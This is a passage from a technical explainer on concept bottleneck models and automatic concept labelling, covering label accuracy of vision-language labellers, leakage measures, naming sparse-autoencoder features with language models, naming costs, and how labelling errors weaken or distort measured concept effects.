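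Grounding DINO's precision of 0.97 on birds is surprising, since false marks were its main error in the earlier comparison with CUB. The reason may be that VLG-CBM searches each picture only for the concepts of its class. CUB gives all pictures of a species the same concept labels, so a detector that searched only for those concepts would make almost no false marks. Precision may therefore be lower on pictures whose class is unknown.

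Debole and colleagues also report concept accuracy as the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a picture with a concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Ten of the 12 values for bottleneck models trained on automatic labels are below 0.5, which would mean that most of these models rank pictures worse than chance. A check on LLaVA-Phi3's own labels suggests a problem with the reported values. For yes-or-no labels, the area equals the average of sensitivity and specificity. LLaVA-Phi3's precision and sensitivity on the shapes imply a specificity of about 0.88 and an area of about 0.51, but the paper gives 0.37. The published values may be areas under a different curve, such as precision against sensitivity, so precision and sensitivity are safer evidence.

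### Good answers from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained a bottleneck model on each set of labels and compared each model with one trained on the human or known labels. The table gives the F1 score for the final task and, after the slash, a leakage score explained below.

| Model and source of its labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, human or known labels | 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.10 |
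| Label-free CBM, CLIP | 0.96 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.01 |
| LaBo, CLIP | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.02 |
| Simple baseline, LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.54 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.02 |

Label-free CBM recognised the red pill almost as well as the model with correct labels, although CLIP was wrong about most of the concepts. On faces, every model with automatic labels did at least as well as the one with human labels. A user who saw only these task scores would have no reason to doubt the concept labels.

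The concept scores often mixed several concepts together. Debole and colleagues trained collections of decision trees to predict the true concepts from a model's scores, and measured whether each score was informative about mainly one concept. The result is 1 if each score was, and 0 if each was equally informative about all the concepts. On the shapes, the model with correct labels reached 0.99 and the others 0.20 to 0.28. In Label-free CBM, the score for "green object" also reflected green and lime floors and walls. A green wall could therefore raise this score for a picture of a blue object, and the explanation would wrongly mention a green object.

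One reason for the good answers is purely mathematical. Suppose a picture has the embedding $z$, a concept layer multiplies it by a matrix $W_c$, and the final classifier multiplies the result by $W_f$. If nothing happens in between, the two steps amount to one:

$$W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c)\, z = W z$$

The model is then an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding, and the concepts only restrict which matrices $W$ it can use. Each concept contributes one direction in the embedding space, and the classifier can combine these directions freely. With enough different directions, it can form any $W$, whatever the concepts are called. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* demonstrates this with models that used random strings of letters as concepts and still classified more than 85% of pictures correctly on the 100-class dataset ImageNet100. Terms from Roman law also worked.

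The Label-free CBM that Debole and colleagues tested on shapes and faces consisted of two linear layers on top of CLIP. Recognising a red pill requires only one suitable direction, and a combination of 42 wrongly named concepts can easily provide it. This may also explain why models with thousands of generated concepts classify better. Debole and colleagues found lower accuracy on CUB than the original papers reported, and suggest that the shorter human vocabulary let less information through.

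On CUB, all the models except LaBo had another shortcut. They used a network already trained to recognise CUB's species, which could pass on species information through almost any set of concepts. LaBo lacked that training and scored only 0.27.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes setting negative values in the concept layer to zero, a non-linear step that prevents the two matrices from reducing to one. The choice of concepts then affects accuracy. This correction is useful, but the layer still learns to reproduce the vision-language model's scores, so a picture that CLIP wrongly matches to "stove" still gets a high stove score.

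Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on 11 datasets using the same CLIP image encoder. Averaged over the datasets, an ordinary linear classifier was right 76.3% of the time, VLG-CBM 75.8%, LaBo 75.1% and Label-free CBM 72.2%. The concept-based methods were only slightly less accurate than the linear classifier, but accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that uses accurate concepts from one that predicts well without them.

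### Leakage

Leakage is information in a predicted concept score that helps the final prediction but is not part of the concept. Suppose a model gives stoves in kitchens a score of 0.95 and camping stoves 0.80. Both scores correctly indicate a stove, but the final classifier can learn that 0.95 means "kitchen". The explanation would then list the stove as the reason for predicting "kitchen", when the model had relied on the surroundings.

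Knab and colleagues trace the problem to incomplete vocabularies. A bottleneck model works as intended only if its concepts cover everything in the input that matters for the answer. If they leave something out, the model either loses that information or hides it in the concept scores.

Leakage also occurs in models trained on correct concept labels. Researchers first demonstrated it in joint training and later in sequential training, according to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022). Joint training directly rewards the concept layer for helping with the answer. Sequential training does not, but the concept scores still vary with other features of the picture, and the final classifier learns to use that variation. Independent training prevents this because the final classifier is never trained on predicted scores.

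*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes the simplest test, which uses handwritten digits with labels arranged so that knowing the true concept does not help to predict the answer. If the predicted concept scores do help, they must contain information other than the concept.

Most real datasets have no concepts that are known to be useless, so Debole and colleagues use a gradual version of this test. They order the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, starting with the weakest. They then train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ concepts, one using the true labels and the other the model's scores. Writing $F^{\text{pred}}_\ell$ and $F^{\text{true}}_\ell$ for the F1 scores of the two classifiers and $k$ for the number of concepts, they calculate

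$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\left(F^{\text{pred}}_\ell - F^{\text{true}}_\ell,\, 0\right)}{1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F^{\text{true}}_\ell}$$

LEAK divides the average advantage of the predicted scores by the largest average advantage they could have had. For example, with three concepts, the classifier on true labels might reach F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, and the classifier on predicted scores 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85. The advantages are 0.20, 0.10 and zero, which average 0.10. The largest possible average is 0.33, so LEAK is 0.30.

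The measure gave sensible results on artificial data. Random concepts had a LEAK of 0.02, and noisy versions of the true concepts had a LEAK of 0.001. Scores with the answer hidden in them had a LEAK of 0.58 to 0.96, depending on how much noise the researchers added.

In the results above, the model trained on human labels leaks on all three datasets. On faces it scored 0.41, almost the same as LaBo, and the concepts "big lips" and "bald" contributed the most. For instance, a short haircut could slightly raise the "bald" score of someone who is not bald, which would help predict gender. So human labels improve the concepts but do not guarantee that the final classifier uses only their intended meaning.

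The low LEAK scores on CUB are weaker evidence of low leakage than they appear, because a model that predicts the species badly cannot outperform the true labels by much, whatever its concepts contain. LaBo has a LEAK of 0.01 on CUB and an F1 of 0.27. Debole and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between leakage and task performance on CUB and interpret it as a sign that leakage improves performance. The measure itself may produce part of this correlation, because only models that predict well can score high. The comparison also favours the predicted scores, because they can vary continuously and the true labels are binary. For example, a "bald" score that also reflected how much hair someone has would count as leakage, although many people would consider that part of the concept.

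### When the labeller knows the answer

The way the labels were made probably explains the highest leakage score, 0.99. Debole and colleagues included the class of each picture in their questions to LLaVA-Phi3. In CelebA the class is the person's gender, so the model had this information when it labelled features such as lipstick or a goatee. It could have based uncertain labels on what was typical for that gender. A concept layer trained on such labels would learn to detect gender under 39 different concept names. Consistent with this, the "wearing lipstick" score also reflected arched eyebrows, rosy cheeks and necklaces, though these features are probably correlated in the photographs as well.

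Other methods use the class deliberately. Zhao and colleagues label a concept as present only if the language model listed it for the picture's class and its CLIP similarity exceeds 0.20:

$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the class of } x_i \text{ lists concept } j \text{ and } c_j(x_i) > 0.20 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This removes many false matches. CLIP might match "fuselage" to a picture of a whale, but the rule rejects the match because the language model would not list a fuselage for whales. Like VLG-CBM's class lists, the rule also rejects true matches when a picture shows something missing from the list for its class.

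This is an acceptable compromise for building an accurate classifier, but a poor way to label a probe dataset for examining an existing model. If the labels partly reflect the class and the model predicts the class well, the concepts will seem to predict the model's output even if the model ignores them. A labeller for this purpose should receive the picture or text without the class or the model's answer.

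Treating unclear answers as negative causes a smaller error. When LLaVA-Phi3 did not answer yes or no, even after a second request, Debole and colleagues recorded the concept as absent. A model that often gives evasive answers about a sensitive concept would make that concept appear rare. Recording these cases as missing labels would at least let a team count them.

### What stronger models would change

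One objection to these results is that the labellers were weak. CLIP dates from 2021, LLaVA-Phi3 is small, and neither is as capable as the general-purpose models of 2026. Debole and colleagues acknowledge that larger models might label better, but leave the test to future work. They note that designers of bottleneck models rarely use larger models because of the computing cost. That reason is less convincing if one request can cover many concepts. At a hypothetical price of 53 dollars per million labels, labelling all of CUB's photographs for 112 concepts would cost about 70 dollars.

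Stronger models would probably improve most on the shapes. Recognising a red pill in front of a blue wall is a simple visual task, and models seem to fail at it because the pictures are unusual, not because the concepts are difficult. SAM 3 already comes fairly close to human performance on everyday objects, but its much weaker results in specialised domains suggest slower progress there.

Faces are a harder case because some of CelebA's concepts, such as "attractive", "young", "big nose" and "oval face", are matters of opinion. A low score may therefore only mean that the model applies a different standard from that of CelebA's annotators, and a more capable model would not necessarily agree with them more often.

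CUB's labels describe the typical bird of each species, so a better labeller could get a worse score. A model that correctly reported that a bird's wings were hidden would disagree with the labels, while one that identified the species and gave its field-guide description would match them almost perfectly. A high score on CUB would therefore be weak evidence that a model can label what is visible in a particular photograph.

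For text, CEBaB's restaurant reviews provide a better reference because five people labelled each one. Researchers can compare how often a model and a typical worker each disagree with the majority label. If the model disagrees no more often than the worker, it would be an adequate replacement for one worker, though perhaps not for five.

More accurate labels would not prevent leakage, since the model trained on human labels had it too. Teams can reduce the remaining labelling errors without waiting for stronger models. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that having experts label as little as 1% of the data produced more accurate concepts than purely automatic methods.

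## Features found inside the model and named afterwards

The labellers described so far mostly start with a name, such as "stove", and look for inputs that fit it. Researchers can instead find recurring patterns, or features, in the explained model's activations first and name them afterwards, which requires no concept labels at the start. Once a feature is named, they can also use it to label inputs with almost no extra work, because every picture that activates the "stove" feature gets the label "stove".

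The cost then depends on the number of features $F$ instead of the number of inputs:

$$\text{cost} = F \times (p_{\text{name}} + p_{\text{test}})$$

Here $p_{\text{name}}$ is the price of naming one feature and $p_{\text{test}}$ is the price of checking the name. In the kitchen example, labelling 10,000 photographs for 500 concepts takes five million judgements, while naming 500 features takes 500 descriptions. But a wrong name makes every label from that feature misleading.

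### Clusters of image segments

ACE (automated concept-based explanation) finds the concepts behind one class at a time. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) uses 50 pictures of a class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Large segments can capture whole objects, while small ones can capture textures. ACE stretches each of these 7,250 segments to the classifier's input size and records the classifier's activations at a late layer. A clustering algorithm groups segments with similar activations, and ACE discards those far from the centre of their group. Each remaining group is treated as a concept, and its segments become the example pictures that TCAV uses to score the concept's importance to the class. For police vans, TCAV scored the lettering on the vehicle as important but not the asphalt.

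About 30 people tested whether the groups made sense by picking the picture that did not belong from each set of six. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for human-labelled concepts from Broden. Both results are so close to perfect that the test cannot show which concepts are better. ACE had also removed the segments that fitted their groups worst, which makes the picture that does not belong easier to spot.

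People agreed less about what to call the concepts. When participants described a group of pictures in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". A classifier that relies on faces may behave differently from one that relies on people, so the choice of word changes the explanation even when everyone agrees the pictures belong together.

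The concepts affected the classifier's predictions, whatever names people gave them. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from each picture, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the pictures it had previously got right. They also placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier recognised more than 80% of these collages.

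ACE can only find concepts that fit inside an image segment, so it cannot find properties of the whole picture, such as "cosy". Its segmentation algorithm is fast but crude, and some segments mix several objects or show nothing meaningful.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers use it because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Unlike a clustering algorithm, which puts each segment in one group, it can describe an input as a combination of features, such as "stove", "metal" and "indoors".

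The version that De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, apply to image classifiers has two steps. An encoder turns the activations $a$, a list of $n$ numbers, into $m$ feature values $h$. A decoder then reconstructs the activations from those values:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\left(W_E^\top (a - b_D) + b_E\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^\top h + b_D$$

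ReLU sets negative values to zero, so most features can be completely inactive. The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b_E$ and $b_D$ are what the network learns. Training on $N$ inputs minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left( \lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h_i \rVert_1 \right)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the sum of the feature values. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a feature with a value of 2 adds 0.002 to the loss, so activating it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than 0.002. On ImageNet, De Santis and colleagues trained 8,192 features on 2,048 activations, and about 39 features were active per picture on average.

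This loss rewards features that reconstruct the activations with few features active at a time, whether or not a person can recognise them, so someone has to check. De Santis and colleagues found no settings that worked for all their datasets, so they adjusted the autoencoder for each one and looked through example pictures. Most features seemed interpretable when the other measures were good, but the researchers say that interpretability cannot be guaranteed. They also removed features that were rarely or never active, since these contributed almost nothing to the classifier's accuracy.

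Autoencoders for language models are much larger. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4. At one minute per feature, naming them all by hand would take about 133 years of full-time work and cost 3.2 million dollars at a wage of 12 dollars an hour.

### Names from experts

Manual naming is feasible for small networks, and in specialised fields it may be the only trustworthy option. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), Wu, Peck and colleagues asked two breast radiologists and a medical physicist to name units in four networks that detect breast cancer. For each unit, the experts saw the pieces of mammogram that activated it most strongly, with the active region highlighted, and could open the whole mammogram.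 They then recorded whether the pieces showed a recognisable phenomenon, what it was, and how it related to cancer.

The experts examined 134 units. Each survey contained only 40 to 50 because the networks often had too many units for three people to examine them all. Wu and colleagues chose some units because their top pieces mostly contained cancer and others at random, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all units an expert could name.

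Many of the named units matched the standard vocabulary that radiologists use for mammograms, including "calcifications" and "masses with spiculated edge" (a spiky outline). The networks had learned these patterns from training labels that recorded only whether a piece of mammogram contained cancer. Other units had no clear link to cancer, and some responded to a mixture, such as masses together with calcifications. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the three experts gave a unit the same name. With ACE, people disagreed considerably even about everyday pictures, so one expert's name for a unit is best treated as an informed opinion.

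*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that extracts up to 3,000 concepts from an image classifier and trains a bottleneck model on them. The model can classify images without concept names, but people cannot understand its explanations until someone names the concepts. Schrodi and colleagues call manual naming the method's main limitation and say it does not scale. For a case study, they named the concepts for only ten ImageNet classes.

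Even this small set contained doubtful names. In one example, the model mistook an electric ray for a stingray, and the concepts behind its decision included "blue dotted ray skin", "dotted ray skin", "blue/green dots" and "green". The researchers labelled another concept with a question mark because they could not tell what it represented.

### Names from a language model

A language model can do the same job much faster. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that runs the explained model on ten million tokens of text and records when each feature is active. For each feature, it then gives a second language model 40 short passages in which the feature was active, with the active words marked and their activation strengths listed after each passage. The second model writes a description of what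 the passages have in common.

In one example, the passages included "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The resulting description was "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", often with a sense of return or reversal.

A plausible description may still be wrong, so the pipeline tests whether it predicts activation on other passages. In a test called detection, a language model reads the description and decides for each passage whether the feature is active. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and decides whether the feature is active on those words. In simulation, an older test, it predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

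Fuzzing and detection measure different things. Suppose a feature responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but is named "the word stop". Fuzzing may give this name a good score, because "stop" is the active word in the passages. Detection gives it a lower score if the test includes passages about bus stops, where the feature is inactive.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, of how well 81 descriptions fitted 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.32 for the cheapest test, which compares embeddings of the description and the passages. An automatic score therefore helps to find poor names but cannot replace a human check of at least a sample.

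A feature must also be active in enough text before anyone can name it. In one autoencoder with 131,000 features, 15% were never active in ten million tokens and 30% were active at most 200 times. A rare concept that would be expensive to label by hand can therefore also be hard to name as a feature.

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, insert a feature's decoder direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstructed activations, into a language model and train the model's later layers to describe it, instead of collecting passages for each feature. The trained system can also name features it has not seen and, with a small adapter, features from other language models. This would remove much of the work of gathering evidence for names, though users would still need to test the descriptions.

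### The price of a million names

The cost of automatic naming follows from the number of tokens per feature. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source language models and tools, measured an average of 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens in 2024. At the invented prices used earlier for labelling pictures and reviews, $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, a million names would cost

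$$10^6 \times \frac{963 \times 1 + 30 \times 4}{10^6} = 1{,}083 \text{ dollars}$$

EleutherAI estimated that naming the features would cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Testing the names costs far more. The table takes the price of naming with Claude from EleutherAI and all other prices from Paulo and colleagues. Each test uses 100 passages per feature.

| Task for one million features | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
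|---|---|---|
| Naming | 200 dollars | 3,400 dollars |
| Detection | 5,880 dollars | 55,000 dollars |
| Fuzzing | 6,760 dollars | 62,000 dollars |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 36,000 dollars | 315,000 dollars |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 187,000 dollars | 2.2 million dollars |

With Llama, checking a name by detection costs about 29 times as much as producing it. The 200-dollar figure may be too low, since the 40 passages alone would cost about 440 dollars at the token price implied by the detection figure, but this hardly changes the comparison. EleutherAI's estimate for detection and fuzzing is much lower, at 125 dollars with GPT-4o mini, because it covers only five passages per feature.

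These prices are from 2024, so a team should recalculate them for current models. The ratio of naming cost to testing cost will probably change less, because it depends mainly on how much text each step uses.

Human checks would cost more. If people rated five passages per feature, took 20 seconds per passage and earned 12 dollars an hour, checking a million features would cost about 333,000 dollars. Checking a random sample of 300 features would cost 100 dollars and could estimate the share of bad names to within about six percentage points, but it would not show which of the other features had bad names.

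### How names go wrong

A feature's name can be too broad or too narrow, and the two mistakes affect an explanation differently. EleutherAI gives the example of a "stop" feature. The name "the word stop" is too broad, so a user who sees that the feature is inactive may wrongly conclude that the text does not contain "stop". The name "stop after don't" is too narrow, so a user will wrongly assume that "don't" is present when the feature responds to "won't stop".

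A language model shown only the examples that activate a feature most strongly tends to give the feature too narrow a name. Paulo and colleagues found that such names were better for ruling out passages where the feature was inactive but missed more passages where it was weakly active. Choosing examples from the whole range of activation strengths gave better scores on average, but some names became too vague to be useful. A test that uses only the strongest examples cannot show that a name is too narrow, because the name was based on the same kind of example.

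A name can also score well in testing and still produce far more false matches than true ones, as with object detectors and taggers. Paulo and colleagues score names on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but a feature is typically active in fewer than 0.01% of passages. If the language model that applies the name matches it to 10% of inactive passages, a million passages would yield about 100,000 false matches and at most 100 true ones. Unless nearly all of the false matches are that language model's mistakes, the feature is inactive in most passages that fit its name, and anyone who used it to find such passages would miss most of them.

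EleutherAI also tried the reverse test, in which a language model read a description and wrote ten sentences meant to activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the 300 descriptions tested, the sentences failed to activate it. The descriptions may have lacked important context, or the language model may have written poor examples.

Some features cannot be named well from the inputs that activate them, because they mainly affect what the model writes next. One feature that EleutherAI examined was active on unrelated function words and punctuation, which had no common pattern for the naming model to describe. Its effect was to make words such as "she" and "her" more likely. Such a feature may help to explain an output, but it cannot be used to label a concept in the input.

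For image models, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test names by drawing them. An image generator produces pictures from a unit's name, and the unit's activations on these pictures are compared with its activations on ordinary control pictures. If $A_1$ contains the activations on $m$ generated pictures and $A_0$ those on $n$ control pictures, the main score is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]$$

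The score is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more strongly. A useless name should score about 0.5 and a perfect one 1. Kopf and colleagues checked the method on units in the output layer, whose correct names are known because each unit represents a class. Correct names scored 0.98 to 0.99 on average, and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49.

They then scored three naming methods on 50 units from each of six networks:

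| Method | Where the name comes from | Average AUC in each network |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | A captioning model writes it | 0.44–0.65 |
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP chooses from 20,000 common words and the dataset's labels | 0.78–0.95 |
| INVERT | The dataset label that best matches the unit's activations | 0.73–0.96 |

MILAN's names were hardly better than random ones, perhaps partly because they included names such as "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator cannot draw well. INVERT had an advantage because it chooses names using the same kind of score that CoSy uses to evaluate them. With all the methods, names for units in earlier layers scored lower, which fits the previous finding that people agree less about colours and textures than about objects.

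CoSy does not report what share of names are wrong, since any cutoff between right and wrong scores would be arbitrary. It also tests only whether the named thing activates the unit. If a unit responds to all fur but is named "dog", pictures of dogs will activate it more than most control pictures, and the name will score well. A user would then mistake every cat that activates the unit for a dog. Finding this error requires looking at the pictures that activate the unit, including those that activate it only moderately.

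### Bottlenecks built from discovered features

Bottleneck models allow a comparison between discovered concepts and concepts that people labelled. Schrodi and colleagues obtained theirs by approximating a table of activations $A$, with one row per picture, as the product of two smaller tables:

$$A \approx U C^\top$$

The columns of $C$ are directions in the activation space that serve as concepts, and $U$ records how much of each concept a picture contains. No entry in $C$ or $U$ may be negative. On CUB, a bottleneck with 200 discovered concepts classified 74.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 58.8% for one that used concept vectors fitted on 112 human-labelled attributes. The original network reached 76.7%.

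This result favours discovery only as a way to preserve accuracy. Schrodi and colleagues warn that a direct comparison is hardly possible because the two models had different numbers of concepts. Directions chosen to reproduce the network's activations will retain more of the information it uses, whether or not anyone can name them. The advantage of human attributes is that their meaning is known, even if they leave out something the network uses.

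De Santis and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on a classifier's activations and ask GPT-4.1 to name each of the autoencoder's features. They show it ten pictures that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Half of the second set are chosen to resemble the first, which should discourage overly broad names. The method rejects class names and merges features whose names mean almost the same thing.

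De Santis and colleagues regard a name as only a hypothesis about what a feature does, so they train a new concept layer for the bottleneck rather than using the autoencoder's features directly. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 pictures per concept, half of which activated the feature, and the new layer learns from these labels. This makes the concept scores follow the names more closely, but the scores may no longer match what the original network computed. For example, if GPT-4.1 names a fur feature "dog", the new layer learns to detect dogs, and the explanation no longer describes the original feature.

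Naming cost 2 cents per concept and labelling 14 cents. The total comes to about 44 dollars for the 278 concepts used on CUB and about 424 dollars for the 2,648 used on ImageNet. Labelling cost about 140 dollars per million labels. The saving comes mainly from using the features to choose which pictures to label. Labelling every ImageNet picture for every concept with Grounding DINO would have taken about 300 days on one graphics processor, according to De Santis and colleagues. At the four dollars an hour assumed earlier, that is about 28,800 dollars.

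To save money, GPT-4.1 labelled pictures in grids of 25, next to another grid of pictures that strongly activated the feature. De Santis and colleagues tested this on 293 CUB attributes against the crowd workers' labels:

| How GPT-4.1 saw the pictures | Agreement with CUB labels |
|---|---|
| Grid of 25, name only | 65.9% |
| Grid of 25, with example pictures | 69.5% |
| One at a time, with example pictures | 74.0% |

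Labelling one picture at a time would have raised the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Agreement with the CUB labels is low even in the best case, though those labels contain many errors. The agreement figures are also hard to interpret without knowing how many test pictures had each attribute. If half did, guessing would give 50%, but if the pictures were a random sample, always answering "absent" would do much better than GPT-4.1, since most birds lack most of the 312 attributes.

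De Santis and colleagues compared their model, which uses discovered concepts, with a version of VLG-CBM that labels every picture for every concept, regardless of the picture's class. They limited both models to about five concepts per decision, counting the concepts needed to account for 95% of a class's score. On CUB, their model was right 73.7% of the time and VLG-CBM 69.1%. Their model's concept layer also predicted its own labels better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM's.

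The second difference probably overstates the advantage of discovered concepts. Each model's score measures agreement with its own automatic labels, and GPT-4.1 may have produced more consistent labels than Grounding DINO. The new method also labels pictures on which a feature was either strongly active or inactive and leaves out most borderline cases.

Leakage also remains a problem. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the concept names with random phrases such as "bird pizza" before labelling, the model lost accuracy with about five concepts per decision, but with ten or more it did about as well as with the real names. The original VLG-CBM, using its class lists, nearly matched the ordinary network's accuracy with random phrases and only one or two concepts per decision. This confirms that such lists can pass on the answer through the labels.

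Highlighting the relevant region of an image can also lead to wrong names. In pictures of skin lesions, the naming model, GPT-4.1, gave some features names about skin tone, probably because it was describing slight colour changes caused by the highlighting.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

The main argument for discovery is that people can test only the concepts they think of. Ghorbani and colleagues raise this objection to methods such as TCAV, for which an analyst must choose the concepts in advance. Using ACE, they found that the most important concept for recognising basketball was the players' jerseys, not the ball. An analyst might never have collected pictures of jerseys. The mammogram study found a unit that responded to the chest muscle, which is not in the radiologists' vocabulary for signs of cancer.

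Discovery may be even more useful when a model has learned concepts that its users don't know. De Santis and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero that no labelled dataset could have contained beforehand, and taught them to chess grandmasters.

Unfamiliar concepts are also the hardest to name correctly, because a language model has to describe them in existing words and there are no reference labels to check its descriptions against. The basketball example was easy to check because "jersey" is an ordinary concept once someone has noticed it. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 of the training pictures and found jerseys in 48, which explains how the classifier could have come to rely on jerseys.

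Discovering features is less useful when the user already knows which concept matters. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier uses stoves must first find the right feature among thousands or millions. Searching by name works only if the names are accurate, and a feature named for stoves may respond to kitchen appliances in general. Checking what it responds to requires pictures with and without stoves, and the user could use the same pictures to fit a concept activation vector directly.

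## How labelling errors change the explanation

Every labeller makes mistakes. These can make a concept's effect look weaker, attribute one concept's effect to another, or turn a concept vector towards something else. They can also make the explanation show an effect that the explained model does not have. Which of these happens depends on the error rate, how common the concept is, what it occurs with, and whether the errors are related to the explained model's output.

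### Weakened effects

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a labeller treats inputs whose true status is known. An analyst who compares marked photographs with unmarked ones needs to know the reverse, namely how many photographs in each group have the right label. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of marked inputs that have the concept, which earlier sections called precision. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unmarked inputs that lack it. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* gives the conversion for a concept with frequency $\pi$ and a labeller with sensitivity $s$ and specificity $t$:

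$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)}, \qquad \text{NPV} = \frac{(1-\pi)t}{(1-\pi)t + \pi(1-s)}$$

Suppose a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity goes through the 10,000 photographs in the kitchen example. It marks 450 of the 500 photographs with stoves and 950 of the 9,500 without, so the PPV is 450/1,400, or 0.32. Only 50 of the 8,600 unmarked photographs contain a stove, so the NPV is 0.994.

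The simplest case is non-differential error. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines this as error whose rates do not depend on the outcome, which in an explanation is the explained model's output. If $c$ is the true concept, $\hat{c}$ its label and $y$ the model's score, then

$$P(\hat{c} = 1 \mid c, y) = P(\hat{c} = 1 \mid c)$$

Among photographs with stoves, the labeller is then no more likely to mark those with high kitchen scores than those with low ones. The same holds among photographs without stoves.

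Let $\mu$ be the average score without a stove and $\delta$ the amount a stove adds. A share PPV of the marked photographs and a share 1 − NPV of the unmarked ones contain a stove, so

$$E[y \mid \hat{c}=1] = \mu + \delta \cdot \text{PPV}, \qquad E[y \mid \hat{c}=0] = \mu + \delta\,(1 - \text{NPV})$$

Subtracting the second average from the first gives the measured effect:

$$\delta_{\text{measured}} = \delta\,(\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)$$

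In the example, the measured effect is 0.40 × (0.321 + 0.994 − 1), or about 0.13. A labeller that is right 90% of the time therefore shrinks the measured effect by about two thirds, mostly because false marks outnumber true ones.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV | Measured effect (true effect 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.32 | 0.994 | 0.13 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.34 | 1.000 | 0.14 |
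| 90% | 99% | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.96 | 0.974 | 0.38 |

For a rare concept, specificity matters far more than sensitivity. A labeller that misses half the stoves but almost never marks one that isn't there gives a measured effect close to the true one. This affects the choice of detection threshold. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the number of stoves found from 400 to 480, but would cut the measured effect from 0.27 to 0.13.

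A weaker effect is also harder to distinguish from chance. The number of photographs needed to detect it grows by a factor of roughly $1/[(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)(s+t-1)]$, which is about four for the first labeller in the table. According to *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies*, this kind of error makes real effects easier to miss but should not make false positives more common in simple cases.

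In *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020) prove a corresponding result for questions about text, such as whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. The estimate can be wrong by any amount unless they first adjust for other properties of the text that affect the outcome, such as its topic. After this adjustment, using a classifier's labels weakens the estimated effect but keeps its sign, provided the labels are better than chance and the property pushes the outcome in the same direction in every text. In tests on Amazon reviews with simulated sales, estimates could become unreliable when the labels were less than 80% accurate.

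The second condition can easily fail. Suppose a stove raises the kitchen score by 0.20 in indoor photographs and lowers it by 0.10 in outdoor ones, where it is usually a camping stove. If half the photographs are outdoors, the average effect is +0.05. But if the labeller makes more errors in cluttered rooms, PPV + NPV − 1 might be 0.3 indoors and 0.9 outdoors. The measured average would then be (0.06 − 0.09)/2 = −0.015, which has the wrong sign.

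### Credit for the wrong concept

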